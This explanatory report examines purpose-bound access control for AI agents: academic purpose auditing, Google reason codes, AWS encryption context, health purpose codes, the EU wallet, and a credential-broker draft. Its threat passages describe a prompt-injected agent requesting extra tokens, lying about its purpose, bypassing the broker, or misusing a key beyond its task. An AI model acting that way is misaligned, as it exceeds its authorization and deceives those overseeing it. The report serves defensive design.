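The definition is useful for enforcing a policy only if it matches what people take the policy to mean. Many earlier methods seemed to be based on the view that an action is for a purpose if it actually advances that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues tested this view against their own in a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the 207 people who completed the survey, they excluded 20 who missed two or more factual questions about the scenarios, leaving 187.

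Participants read a hospital policy that lets staff share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to treat that patient. In each of four scenarios, a case worker shares a record. The case worker's sole goal is either to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and the specialist's treatment either succeeds or fails.

| Case worker's goal | Treatment | Participants who said the case worker obeyed the policy | Participants who said the sharing was for treatment |
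|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 99% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 98% |
| Cut costs | Succeeded | 24% | 23% |
| Cut costs | Failed | 17% | 20% |

Changing the goal shifted the answers about the policy by more than 70 percentage points, while changing the outcome shifted them by less than eight. This is strong evidence against judging purpose by results. But the questionnaire always described the case worker's plan, which the researchers concede may have prompted people to think in terms of plans. Participants also knew the case worker's goal, which an auditor doesn't know. The survey therefore supports the definition but doesn't test how well the algorithm judges real logs.

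### Imperfect planners, mixed purposes and missing models

The algorithm assumes that people plan perfectly, so an honest employee who misses the best plan will fail an audit under an "only for" rule. In 2011, Tschantz and colleagues saw some benefit in such false alarms because they show where someone could plan better. The error is worse under a prohibition, because someone who pursues a forbidden purpose clumsily may take actions that no optimal plan for it contains, and the algorithm will then report compliance. Tschantz and colleagues suggest also checking for actions that fit no permitted purpose and advance the forbidden one at least somewhat. AI agents can plan badly too. An agent that consults payroll out of thoroughness when every payment already matches would fail the audit, just as a spying agent would.

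The model also handles only one purpose at a time, which is manageable if someone pursues purposes one after another. For example, Yahoo's privacy policy ruled out contacting children for marketing. Suppose Yahoo renamed its games site for marketing reasons and then told all the site's users, including children, to update their bookmarks. Tschantz and colleagues would count the message as customer service, because Yahoo was planning for that purpose when it decided to send the message.

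Purposes are harder to separate when someone pursues them at the same time. A man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington, which will pay for his travel there. For either event alone he would drive, which is cheaper, but he can't drive to both in time, so he flies to both. The conference could refuse to pay for the Washington flight because he would have driven if he hadn't had the meeting. His employer has even less reason to pay for it. If each flight instead counts as serving both events, since he would have taken neither for one event alone, the conference might owe him for the New York flight. Tschantz and colleagues leave the problem unsolved. It would arise for any agent that reconciles invoices and prepares a cost report in the same run.

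The largest practical obstacle is building a model of the environment. Someone has to list the states and actions, estimate the probabilities and score how well each action serves each purpose. In the payroll example, the result for the unexplained payment depends on the estimated 80% chance that payroll will explain it. If the chance were below one in six, posting with the gap would be the better plan, and the algorithm would report a violation.

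Computation was also slow. In the medical records example, one audit took up to 27 seconds on a laptop when the model tracked the physician's last two actions, and up to 70 minutes when it tracked three. Faster computers shorten the audits, but the model still needs its probabilities. Instead of using such a model, some newer designs for AI agents ask a language model whether a request fits the task.

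In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), Tschantz, Datta and Wing suggest either learning the model by observing many agents, or requiring the audited agent to supply the model it used and checking whether its actions fit. The second option would make a stated reason much more specific. The invoice agent would have to say how likely payroll was to explain the payment, and the company could compare that figure with past reconciliations. Without that comparison, an agent could supply whatever figure justified its request.

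### From access to use

The 2013 paper is mainly about a different problem, which is that access to a record often reveals more than the task requires, and the log doesn't show which parts the reader used. For example, an agent reordering supplies might legitimately open one supplier's invoices and then use the prices to bargain with another supplier.

Tschantz and colleagues describe an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing, although its database returns gender along with other details. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 7 with everyone. If the network uses gender, it does best to look it up and show the matching advertisement. To keep its promise, it has to plan as though it couldn't learn the visitor's gender. If half of its visitors are women, each targeted advertisement then scores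 6 on average, so the network should show everyone the third. The auditor solves the planning problem under this restriction and flags the network if its behavior doesn't match the solution.

A flag can mean that the network used gender, pursued another purpose, had a different model of its environment or planned badly. A network that isn't flagged may still have used gender. If the third advertisement came in two equally good versions, the network could show one to women and the other to men, and each choice would look optimal. An auditor could detect this by comparing how the network treats different visitors.

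### Business processes instead of optimal plans

Other researchers infer purpose from an organization's procedures. Jafari and colleagues, in *Towards defining semantic foundations for purpose-based privacy policies* (2011), determine an action's purpose from its position among related actions in a graph of the organization's business processes. In 2013, Tschantz and colleagues called this approach complementary to one based on planning, because planning can justify the procedures that Jafari's model takes as given. The thesis *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013) uses a monitor to enforce purpose rules while a workflow runs.

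In *On Purpose and by Necessity*, written before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt treat each business process as a purpose. In their example, an online shop's purchase process uses a customer's contact details and card number, while its mass marketing process uses only the contact details. The shop can work out what consent it needs by mapping which process collects and uses each kind of data. It can also tell when to delete data, because a purpose ends when no process that serves it can run again.

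A broker could treat the payroll key the same way, releasing it at the step for unexplained payments and revoking it when the reconciliation ends. This requires no probabilities or rewards, but someone has to write down the process in advance, and a general-purpose agent works out its own steps. Even a well-documented process may not determine the purpose of every action in it. As Basin and colleagues point out, an employee could use the mass marketing process to send a warning about late deliveries, an advertisement or a political appeal. Software may not be able to tell these apart reliably, so they add a step in which a manager approves the text.

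## Services that already check a reason before granting access

An auditor using the method of Tschantz and colleagues has to reconstruct what someone was planning. Several working systems use a simpler method, in which each request includes a reason or a description of the context, and whoever guards the data compares it with a list. Google and Amazon do this for encryption keys, and US health organizations do it for medical records. The European Union will start doing it for identity documents on December 24, 2026.

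### Google Cloud's reason codes

Cloud providers encrypt the customer data they store, so a customer who controls the key can control when the provider reads the data. Before BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can run a query on encrypted data, it has to ask the system that holds the key to decrypt the data. Google's Key Access Justifications feature adds a reason code to that request. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, Google's systems generate a code for every cryptographic operation on an enrolled key, and the customer can set a policy that accepts some codes and refuses others.

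No other system in wide use comes as close to a purpose-bound credential. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* defines twelve codes.

| Code | When Google's systems send it |
|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | The customer's account makes any access to the customer's data that its permissions allow |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Automated systems index, cache, back up or otherwise maintain the data |
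| MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS and MODIFIED_GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | As above, but in the past seven days Google has reset the organization's root account or used emergency access in the same project or folder |
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | Google staff work on a support case that the customer opened |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google staff debug a complex problem, repair a storage failure or offer proactive support |
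| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | Google staff investigate a suspected outage or recover from one |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google checks for security problems, fraud, abuse or breaches of its terms |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google responds to a legal request |
| CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING | A technical problem prevents a more precise code, or the service doesn't support the feature |
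| REASON_NOT_EXPECTED | A service involved in the request hasn't fully adopted the feature |
| REASON_UNSPECIFIED | No reason is available, perhaps because of a bug or a passing error |

Suppose the company with the invoice agent stores its invoices in BigQuery. It holds the key in an external key manager, a system outside Google that a firm such as Thales or Fortanix supplies. Its policy accepts only the first two codes in the table. From Google Cloud's description of external keys, a query would run like this:

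1. An employee queries the quarter's invoices, and BigQuery needs to decrypt them.
2. Google's systems give the request the code CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS.
3. Google sends the encrypted material and the code to the external key manager. The key itself never leaves the key manager.
4. The key manager records the code and looks for it in the company's policy.
5. The policy allows the code, so the key manager removes its layer of encryption and returns the result. Google removes a second layer with key material of its own.
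6. BigQuery runs the query. Google adds the code to the company's audit log, if the company has turned that log on.

If a court then orders Google to hand over the invoices, Google's request to the key manager should arrive with the code THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST. The key manager rejects the request, so Google can't read the invoices. Google can't edit the policy to get around this, because the policy is stored in the external system. Fortanix advertises this use.

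A customer can also leave the key in Google's own key service and let Google enforce the policy, in which case Google both supplies the reason and checks it. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Key Access Justifications with Cloud KMS and Cloud HSM*, only customers using its package for Japan have this option. The log entries are a good model because an auditor can compare the request with the rule without having to find out what the policy was at the time. The example entry in Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* contains the reason code, the list of codes the customer allowed and whether Google enforced that list. For external keys, Google writes its log entry only after the operation, so the key manager has to block disallowed requests when it checks the reason.

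If the company refuses either of the first two codes, its service stops working, and refusing GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE makes it harder for Google to recover from an outage. The hardest choice is how to treat requests without a proper reason. Google recommends accepting CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING, since refusing it could cause an outage when Google has a technical problem. But that code can also stand for support access, so a company that accepts it may let support staff in even if it refuses CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT. Byun and Li's stricter rule for a missing purpose protects the data better, but a company that applied it to every encryption key could lose access to its own data whenever the labelling failed.

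A new connection in Thales's product accepts all clients and all supported reasons until someone narrows the policy, according to *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*. In Google Cloud, a default policy set for a whole organization applies only to new keys, according to *Set default Key Access Justifications policy*.

For AI agents, the main weakness of the codes is that they distinguish who started an access and through which process, but not which task it serves. An agent working through the company's account would produce CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS whether it was reconciling one quarter or exporting every invoice, and so would a thief using the agent's token. The two MODIFIED codes are more informative because they indicate, without relying on the requester to admit anything, that Google recently reset the account with the most power over the organization. An apparently ordinary request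 might then come from someone who has just taken over.

The feature also covers only the moment when stored data is decrypted, and only for customers of Assured Workloads, Google's service for organizations with regulatory requirements.

In *Key Access Justifications*, the product announcement, which Google updated in January 2020, Valente wrote that Google would have no way to decrypt stored data without the customer's approval. That argument rested partly on Google's commitment to protect the integrity of the justifications. A customer whose key is outside Google can cut off all access without relying on that commitment. But a customer that accepts queries and refuses legal requests depends on Google not to send a legal request with the code for a query.

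Google checks its employees' reasons internally. Google Cloud wrote in February 2025 that staff must use tools that evaluate the justification (a support ticket number, for example) along with the person's role and the context. Some requests also need a colleague's approval, and only the legal team can generate a valid justification for legal access. But the customer's key manager receives only the resulting code and can't repeat the check. The customer could do some checking afterwards by looking for a support case or one of its own queries that matches the entry in the key manager's log.

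### AWS's encryption context

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers attach a description to encrypted data and requires the same description to decrypt it. The description, called an encryption context, is a set of name and value pairs such as Purpose=Reconciliation. AWS's *Encryption context* describes it as optional and non-secret. Encryption contexts work with symmetric keys, which both encrypt and decrypt data.

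The mechanism is authenticated encryption with additional data. When the key service encrypts a secret, it also calculates a short check value, or tag, from the key K, the encrypted text c and the context A:

t = Tag(K, c, A)

The context affects the tag but isn't encrypted. When someone requests decryption with a context A′, the service returns the secret only if Tag(K, c, A′) = t. A different context gives a different tag, except with negligible probability, and nobody can calculate the new tag without the key. The two contexts must match exactly, including capitalization, so "reconciliation" won't open a secret encrypted under "Reconciliation".

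To control who may use which context, the customer must also write a policy that allows a role to decrypt only when the request includes a particular key-value pair. AWS's example of a grant, a narrower kind of permission, uses the pair Purpose=Test.

Suppose the company encrypts the ledger's API key with the context Purpose=Reconciliation and the payroll system's API key with Purpose=Payroll. The company's policy lets the invoice agent decrypt only when the request includes Purpose=Reconciliation.

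| What the agent asks for | Context it sends | Policy | Tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger key, to reconcile invoices | Purpose=Reconciliation | Allows | Matches | The agent gets the key |
| Payroll key | Purpose=Payroll | Refuses | Not reached | No key |
| Payroll key | Purpose=Reconciliation | Allows | Doesn't match | No key |
| Ledger key, to research a rival's prices | Purpose=Reconciliation | Allows | Matches | The agent gets the key |

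If the agent gives the true context when it requests the payroll key, the policy refuses the request, and if it lies to satisfy the policy, the tag makes the decryption fail. This is stronger than Byun and Li's check in one respect, because lying about the purpose doesn't help the agent reach data with another label.

The last row shows the limit of this check. The agent only has to repeat the context, which describes the purpose that the company attached to the secret when encrypting it. The context is easy to find because AWS writes it in readable form to CloudTrail, its activity log, and suggests storing part of it next to the encrypted data. Once the agent has the ledger key, the context has no effect on how it uses the key. In practice, the purpose serves as a tamper-proof label on the data, and an arbitrary number would work just as well as "Reconciliation".

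AWS mostly recommends using the context to describe the data. Its disk storage service uses the disk volume's identifier. Describing a file by its path protects against substitution, because decryption fails if someone moves the file and the program builds the context from the new path. The context is less suited to describing purposes, because a secret often serves several and the context must match exactly. Without an equivalent of the purpose tree, the company couldn't encrypt the key under Accounting and let the agent request it under Reconciliation. It would have to keep a separate encrypted copy for each purpose or choose one broad label.

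The log is still useful to an auditor because it connects each decryption with the context supplied. For the same reason, a company shouldn't put anything confidential in a purpose, such as the name of an employee under investigation. A badly written policy can remove the check. AWS warns that one kind of condition, meant for attributes with many values, also matches requests with no encryption context. A policy with this flaw no longer restricts the role, although the tag still protects any secret that the company encrypted with a context. AWS's key service now returns an error when a customer tries to save such a policy.

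### Purposes in health data exchange

Hospitals have a harder time checking the reason for a request when it comes from another organization, whose staff and records they can't inspect. HL7, which sets standards for health data, publishes codes for the purpose of a request, including TREAT for treatment, HPAYMT for payment and HRESCH for research. HL7's *Security for Scalable Registration, Authentication, and Authorization* (2024) is a US guide to requesting records through OAuth. It builds on the Unified Data Access Profiles (UDAP), which let organizations with no prior connection establish trust through digital certificates.

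Suppose a clinic's software automatically requests a patient's record from a hospital. Under HL7's *Security for Scalable Registration, Authentication, and Authorization*, the software signs a short message with its private key and sends it to the hospital's authorization server. The message must identify the clinic and include at least one purpose code. It should also give the name and role of the person behind the request, if known. The clinic can add a link to the patient's consent, but the hospital must be able to open the link.

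The signed message is valid for at most five minutes. The hospital's server checks it and, if it accepts the request, issues an access token that lasts no more than an hour. The purpose is therefore part of the token request, which is where it would be useful to a credential broker. The format also allows a requester that isn't human. HL7 requires the purpose only from software that connects on its own behalf. When a person logs in through the hospital's server, the software leaves out this part of the message.

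The guide lets each trust community, a group of organizations that exchange data under common rules, decide which purposes its members may use and who may claim them. A hospital in a community that allows only treatment and payment could refuse a request marked HRESCH (healthcare research). The guide's rules for these requests don't prescribe a log format, but a hospital that keeps the signed messages will have a good record, since the sender can't easily deny sending them.

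Members can also publish their purposes in advance. A directory guide from the Sequoia Project (2026), a US organization that supports health data exchange, has one field for the purposes an organization sends requests for and another for the purposes a server will answer. A hospital could compare the code in a clinic's request with the clinic's directory entry, and question a request for research if the entry lists only treatment.

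The hospital can't tell from any of this whether the clinic is treating the patient. The guide makes the clinic responsible for ensuring that only authorized staff use its software, and the hospital has to rely on the clinic to do so. If someone at the clinic looked up a neighbour's record under TREAT, the request would still have a valid signature and a permitted code. The request can also list several purposes, in which case the hospital can't tell which of them the data will be used for.

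The consent link is the best independent evidence in the request, because the hospital can read the document and check whether it covers the stated purpose. But the document only shows what the patient agreed to, which may not be what the clinic is doing. The signature mainly adds accountability, because a named organization has signed the stated purpose and may have to answer for it under the community's legal agreements. The XACML privacy profile, by contrast, does not specify where a purpose comes from.

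### The European digital identity wallet

The European Digital Identity Wallet is an app that people will use to store official documents and share details from them with companies and public bodies. Each EU country must offer at least one. A service that wants data from wallets must first register which data it will request, and EU law forbids it to ask for anything else.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025) sets out the registration rules, which apply from December 24, 2026. A service must describe each intended use and list the data it will request for that use. Each country publishes these entries in a searchable public register. A registration certificate carries the same information to the wallet, along with a second certificate that proves the service's identity.

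An online wine shop might register one use, confirming that buyers are adults, and list only proof of age. If the shop later asks a customer's wallet for a home address too, the wallet can check the request against the shop's certificate and find that the address isn't listed. The regulation then requires the wallet to inform the customer, who can refuse to share the address. It doesn't require the wallet to block the request. The national registrar may suspend or cancel the shop's registration for requesting more data than it registered, after weighing the disruption this would cause. The shop would then lose its certificates.

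Registrars must keep the registered information and any changes to it for ten years. These records show what the shop said it would ask for, not each request it made. The EU's underlying regulation covers individual requests by giving users a log of their wallet's transactions.

The original rules required registrars to verify the accuracy of the registered information, automatically where possible, and to reject a registration they couldn't verify. The European Commission amended these rules in July 2026 with *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1730 de la Comisión* (2026). Registrars still verify matters such as the service's identity, but they collect the description of the intended use and the list of data only for transparency. They may not make the service wait for approval of either.

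The wine shop could therefore register "customer verification" as its use and list the buyer's name, address, date of birth and nationality. The registrar wouldn't check whether the shop needed them all, and the wallet wouldn't warn the buyer because every item was on the list. Data protection law would still apply, and a registrar could suspend a misleading entry, but only after somebody noticed it.

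Three months earlier, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had asked for stricter rules. Its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026) argued that a description should be specific enough for someone to verify that the data are necessary and proportionate. The EDPS also recommended mandatory registration certificates and automatic blocking of excessive requests. The final act requires every country to arrange for certificates, which providers must issue automatically after registration. It keeps the warning to users but doesn't add blocking.

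A companion act, the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1731 de la Comisión* (2026), delays the rule on validating registration certificates until August 11, 2028. A wallet might therefore not make the comparison or show the warning for almost 20 months after the registration rules take effect. During that time, the legal limit on what a service may request still applies, and a careful user could look up the service in the public register.

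### Whose word the checker takes

None of these systems can independently verify why someone wants access. Each verifies something nearby.

| System | Who supplies the reason | What the checker can verify | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's reason codes | Google's software | Whether the customer allows the code | That the code fits the access |
| AWS's encryption context | Whoever requests decryption | Whether the context matches the one used for encryption | How the requester will use the secret |
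| Health purpose codes | The requesting organization | The signature, the permitted purposes and any consent document | That the purpose is true |
| EU wallet | The service, when it registers | Whether the requested data are on the registered list | That the service needs the data and will use them as described |

AWS's check is the hardest to fool because it tests something so narrow. The wallet's check is also narrow, since comparing two lists of data requires no judgement about motives. Both checks would give the same result even if the stated purpose were nonsense. The Google and health checks depend on what the reason means, and the checker has to trust that someone is telling the truth.

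How far a stated reason can be trusted depends on who supplies it. An AI agent that writes its own reason is like the clinic, except that the clinic has a legal identity and a reputation to lose, while the agent's reason may come from an injected instruction. As Google's arrangement suggests, a better source is software that sits between the requester and the key and generates the code from information it has about the request. For the invoice agent, this could be the company's task system, which would attach "reconciliation" because an employee had opened a reconciliation task. The agent could still misuse the ledger key during that task, but it couldn't claim to be doing an audit that nobody had ordered.

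The timing of the wallet's registration suggests another safeguard. The wine shop has to commit to a list of data before it meets any particular customer. If the company likewise fixed the agent's purpose and data before the agent opened its first invoice, an instruction hidden in that invoice would come too late to change either. But the agent then couldn't ask for the payroll key when it found an unexplained payment, unless someone had foreseen the need or was available to approve the change.

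## A broker that releases short-lived credentials on a recorded request

If the invoice agent finds an unexplained payment halfway through its task, it needs a way to request the payroll key. A credential broker could check the request and grant access for about a minute. Hartman's Credential Broker for Agents, the March 2026 draft that treats what the agent says about its task as evidence, describes such a broker in detail.

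The design is one person's proposal, not a standard. Hartman, who teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless someone updates it. The draft expired on September 30, 2026, and there seems to be no later version. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman calls the proposal early-stage and asks security practitioners for feedback.

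### A request to post in Slack

In the draft's example, an agent wants to post a team's weekly summary in Slack, a workplace chat service. It fills in a form that Hartman calls a task request envelope.

| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Service | Slack |
| Action | chat.postMessage |
| Resource | The #engineering channel |
| Scope | channels:write |
| Task number | An identifier for the task |
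| Description | "Post weekly standup summary" |
| Lifetime | 60 seconds |

The envelope also contains the agent's identity, a request number, the time and the agent's signature. The request then proceeds as follows:

1. Before the agent asks for anything, an identity system called SPIRE checks which machine and which process it is running in. This check is called attestation. SPIRE then issues a signed identity document that names the user and the session and lasts an hour by default.
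2. The agent sends the envelope to the policy decision point over an encrypted connection on which both sides prove their identity.
3. The policy decision point checks the agent's identity, compares the service, action and scope with the company's policy, and compares the request with the agent's past behavior. It can approve a narrower scope than the agent asked for.
4. It assigns the request to an approval tier. A weekly summary would probably be low-risk, so software would approve it in less than 10 milliseconds.
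5. The policy decision point signs its decision and sends it to a separate component, the credential delivery point. This component fetches the long-lived Slack credential from a vault, uses it to create a 60-second token, and wipes the long-lived credential from its memory.
6. The agent uses the token to post the message.
7. The token expires. The agent can't renew it, and has to go through attestation again to get another.
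8. The broker logs the whole sequence.

Hartman forbids the policy decision point to evaluate the description, which is only meant to help investigators after an incident. The task number isn't grounds for approval either. If the invoice agent requested the payroll key, the broker would therefore reach the same decision whether the description in the envelope was "reconcile invoices" or "compare salaries". In the SANS article, Hartman has the policy decision point check whether the scope is appropriate for the task, but under the draft's rules that check could use only the policy and the agent's usual behavior.

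The Slack example also depends on what kind of token Slack can issue. The company's policy can limit the agent to #engineering, but the scope in the envelope doesn't name a channel, and according to the draft, a token can be only as narrow as the service allows. Hartman lists ways to create short-lived tokens for AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and GitHub, but not for Slack. If a service can't issue short-lived tokens, the broker keeps the credential and makes the call itself.

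### When a person has to approve

| Tier | Kind of request | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, authorized in advance and normal for this agent | Software approves it immediately |
| 2 | Moderate risk, or unusual for this agent | A person gets a notification and has five minutes by default, after which the broker refuses |
| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves it and confirms their identity with a security key or similar device |

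For the invoice agent, reading the quarter's invoices would fit tier 1. Its first request for the payroll key would fit tier 2, because nothing like it appears in the agent's history. This lets the company handle needs it didn't foresee when it set up the task.

Hartman wants these requests to go to people who know the agent or the service, such as the finance team for a billing system, rather than to a general queue. The approver sees the description, so the description can influence their decision even though the software has to ignore it.

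People who approve many routine requests may stop reading them. The draft's remedies include limiting how many requests an agent can send, making approvers pause after a run of approvals, and testing them with harmless requests that look suspicious. Hartman expects these measures to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The security key in tier 3 makes it harder to impersonate an approver. LiteLLM's October attacker, who approved a release with a stolen token, would also have needed an engineer's physical key or device.

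### Separating the decision from the secrets

Hartman separates the policy decision point, which decides who gets access, from the delivery point, which handles the secrets, so that "compromise of one does not yield the other." An attacker who takes over the policy decision point finds no secrets to copy. The delivery point acts only on signed decisions, so an agent can't use it to bypass the policy.

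An attacker gains more by controlling the delivery point than by controlling the policy decision point. An attacker who controls both the policy decision point and an agent could approve that agent's requests and collect short-lived tokens one at a time, which is slower than copying the vault. An attacker who controls the delivery point doesn't need an approval, because the delivery point has access to the vault and handles the long-lived credentials. Hartman rates this threat as critical and accepts that a credential must be exposed briefly in memory while the broker creates a token from it. The draft therefore requires the delivery point to run without a command shell and with restricted network access.

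The broker must also be the agent's only way to reach the systems it uses. If the agent can read the vault, or reach the accounting system with a key left in a file, it can bypass the broker. Hartman recommends network rules that block direct connections, since a compromised agent won't go through the broker voluntarily. The company should also plant fake credentials that no legitimate task needs, so that any attempt to use one raises an alarm.

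### Three ways to deliver access

The draft describes three delivery models, which differ in what an attacker could steal from the agent.

| Model | What the agent holds | What a thief gets from the agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: the broker adds the credential to each call | A session token for the broker | No credential for the service, though the session token may work at the broker until it expires | Every call takes longer, and the broker must understand each service's format |
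| Short-lived token | A temporary credential for the service | Whatever the token permits, until it expires | The service must be able to issue such tokens |
| Real secret, followed by revocation | The long-lived secret | Everything the secret opens, until the broker revokes it | If revocation fails, the secret may work indefinitely |

Hartman prefers short-lived tokens because the agent can then call the service directly, so the broker doesn't become a bottleneck. The third model is only for older systems that offer no alternative.

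The SANS article describes an agent that reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, opens support tickets and sends Slack messages. If the agent stores a key for each, an attacker who hijacks it gets access to all four services. Hartman argues that with a broker, the attacker gets one read-only AWS token that expires in under a minute, and can't reach the other services because the broker hasn't issued tokens for them yet.

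This is true of a thief who copies the token and leaves. But an agent still under the control of an injected instruction can request the other three tokens. Those requests would match the agent's permissions and usual behavior, so the broker might approve them all automatically. Short lifetimes limit a thief with a stolen credential much more than they limit a hijacked agent using its own.

### Tokens that work only for their owner

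An ordinary token works for whoever has it, even if only for 60 seconds. A sender-constrained token also requires proof that the sender is the agent that received it. Hartman uses a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which works like this:

1. The agent creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it gives to the delivery point.
2. The delivery point ties the token to the public key.
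3. With each call, the agent sends the token and a proof signed with the private key.
4. The service checks the signature against the public key and rejects the call if they don't match.

A thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof, which requires the private key, but malware that reads the agent's memory might find both. DPoP doesn't help against prompt injection, because the hijacked agent signs with its own key.

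Both the system that issues the token and the service that receives it have to support DPoP. Posta (2026), in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, notes that GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and most tokens for online business software don't have this check. Posta concludes that most companies should use the proxy model first, which reverses Hartman's preference. The article promotes a proxy called agentgateway, so Posta has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the point about support is strong.

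The two positions overlap in practice. If a service doesn't support DPoP, the draft has the broker check the proof and make the call itself, which is the proxy model. A company that followed that rule would use the proxy for most of the services Posta lists. However, the draft leaves DPoP out of its minimum version, so a basic broker could still issue tokens that anyone who obtains them can use until they expire.

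The proxy also has an advantage in limiting an agent to its task because it handles every call. It could check each adjustment against the $500 ceiling and refuse a request for another quarter's invoices, even if the accounting system enforced neither limit.

The proxy still needs credentials of its own. In Posta's design, each user approves access to a service such as GitHub once in a browser, and the gateway stores the resulting tokens for later calls. The agent never sees them, but the company now has a database of every user's tokens. LiteLLM was an attractive target because it held a similar concentration of credentials. To protect the tokens, Posta's design encrypts the database with a master key kept elsewhere and has a separate broker authorize each decryption.

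### A log that reveals tampering

Hartman's sample log entry records the agent, the service, the action, the scope, the token's lifetime, the decision, the approval tier and any human approver. The log also includes refusals.

The entry contains a hash of the envelope instead of the description, the task number and the name of the Slack channel. A hash is a short value calculated from the envelope's contents, and changing even one letter of the description would produce a different hash. The company also has to keep the envelopes, because nobody can recover a description from its hash. A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the description since the agent wrote it, but the description may have been false from the start.

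To protect the log itself, the draft requires storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The log must also be separate from the rest of the broker, so that an attacker who takes over either the policy decision point or the delivery point can't erase the evidence. An advanced version adds a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

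H is the hash function. If someone deletes entry 40, the hash stored with entry 41 no longer matches, and repairing it changes every later hash. An attacker who could rewrite the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the chain is most useful if the company keeps a copy of a recent hash somewhere else.

If the log is unavailable, the broker must stop issuing credentials. Otherwise an attacker could disable logging and then use the broker unobserved. However, this means a logging failure soon stops every agent that depends on the broker. Google makes the opposite choice when it advises customers to accept a code that may mean its labelling has failed. The draft's emergency procedure lets two people together bypass the policy decision point, for 30 minutes by default, and requires a review afterwards. That access must still be logged, so the procedure doesn't help when logging has failed.

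With short-lived tokens, the broker's log shows which tokens the agent received but not how the agent used them. An investigator needs the service's own records to see that. Hartman recommends checking those records for calls that don't match anything the broker issued. The draft also proposes a future token format that includes the envelope's hash. If the service logged that hash, an investigator could trace each call to the recorded request and its stated reason.

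### HashiCorp Vault's support for agents

Most access products sold for agents in 2026 grant or deny access based on identity and requested action, and don't take a purpose as an input. One example is HashiCorp's Vault, which stores and issues secrets for companies. HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026) list June 17 for the public beta of its agent support and September 1 for the general release.

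An administrator first registers the agent. The agent then sends Vault a signed token from the company's identity system with every request. According to HashiCorp, this token must by default list the access that the agent is requesting, using Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension for detailed permissions. When an agent acts for a user, Vault allows only what falls within all three of these sets:

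user's permissions ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ access listed in the token

The ceiling is the most that the agent may do on a user's behalf. HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* gives the example of a developer, Danielle, whose agent reviews code. Danielle can read and change both the code repository's token and the production passwords, but her agent's ceiling limits it to reading repository tokens.

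| The agent tries to | Danielle's permissions | Agent's ceiling | Access listed in its token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository token | Allow | Allow | Allows | Allowed |
| Change the repository token | Allow | Refuse | Makes no difference | Refused |
| Read a production password | Allow | Refuse | Makes no difference | Refused |
| Read the repository token, with a token that lists only the production password | Allow | Allow | Refuses | Refused |

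Listing the requested access is a sound way to give an agent less access than its user has. HashiCorp's *Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)* states that the list can narrow the agent's permissions but never widen them. But in the tutorial, each item on the list has only a fixed type, the location of a secret and the permitted operations, with no field for a purpose. The closest field in HashiCorp's *Agent registry* is an optional description of the agent's purpose, which an administrator writes once and which doesn't limit anything.

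The sample log entry names Danielle and the agent, the policies that allowed the request, and the exact access listed in the token. An auditor can tell what the agent was allowed to read in that session but not which code review it was working on. A company could look up the session in its task system if it had recorded the connection there.

The tutorial also shows why a short-lived permission to read a secret differs from a short-lived secret. The agent's pass to Vault soon expires, but the agent uses it to read a stored GitHub token, which could keep working after the session ends. This resembles Hartman's third delivery model without the scheduled revocation. For some systems, Vault can avoid this problem by generating temporary credentials.

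In October, after the general release, HashiCorp fixed two flaws in Vault. One could make Vault treat a policy alias as the root policy, and the other might have let requests bypass a prohibition. Such flaws matter more in a broker than in most software because so many other systems depend on its decisions.

### Products that call it intent

Several other companies advertise control over an agent's "intent", but they often use the word to mean the type of action. Apono, now part of the password company 1Password, has "intent policies" that classify each call as read, create, update, delete or admin. Under that scheme, a correct adjustment to the ledger and a fraudulent one would count as the same kind of change.

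Akeyless, which sells a proxy that keeps credentials away from agents, uses a language model to check each action against rules that the customer writes in plain language. Akeyless' *Agentic Runtime Authority* gives the example of a rule that limits agents to read-only database queries. Customers can have several models check an action, and any one of them can block it. Akeyless advertises that it evaluates requests against the agent's intent and task, but the documented inputs to a call include neither. The model receives the query itself, which may not reveal the purpose.

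1Password's own broker comes closer to using a purpose, though indirectly. It releases a credential after checking a signed statement from GitHub that names the repository, branch and automated workflow making the request (Malnick, 2026, *1Password Credential Broker is now in public preview*). Like Byun and Li's registration of applications, this check suits a workflow with a single job better than an agent that works out its own steps. Malnick says additional controls for agents are still in development.

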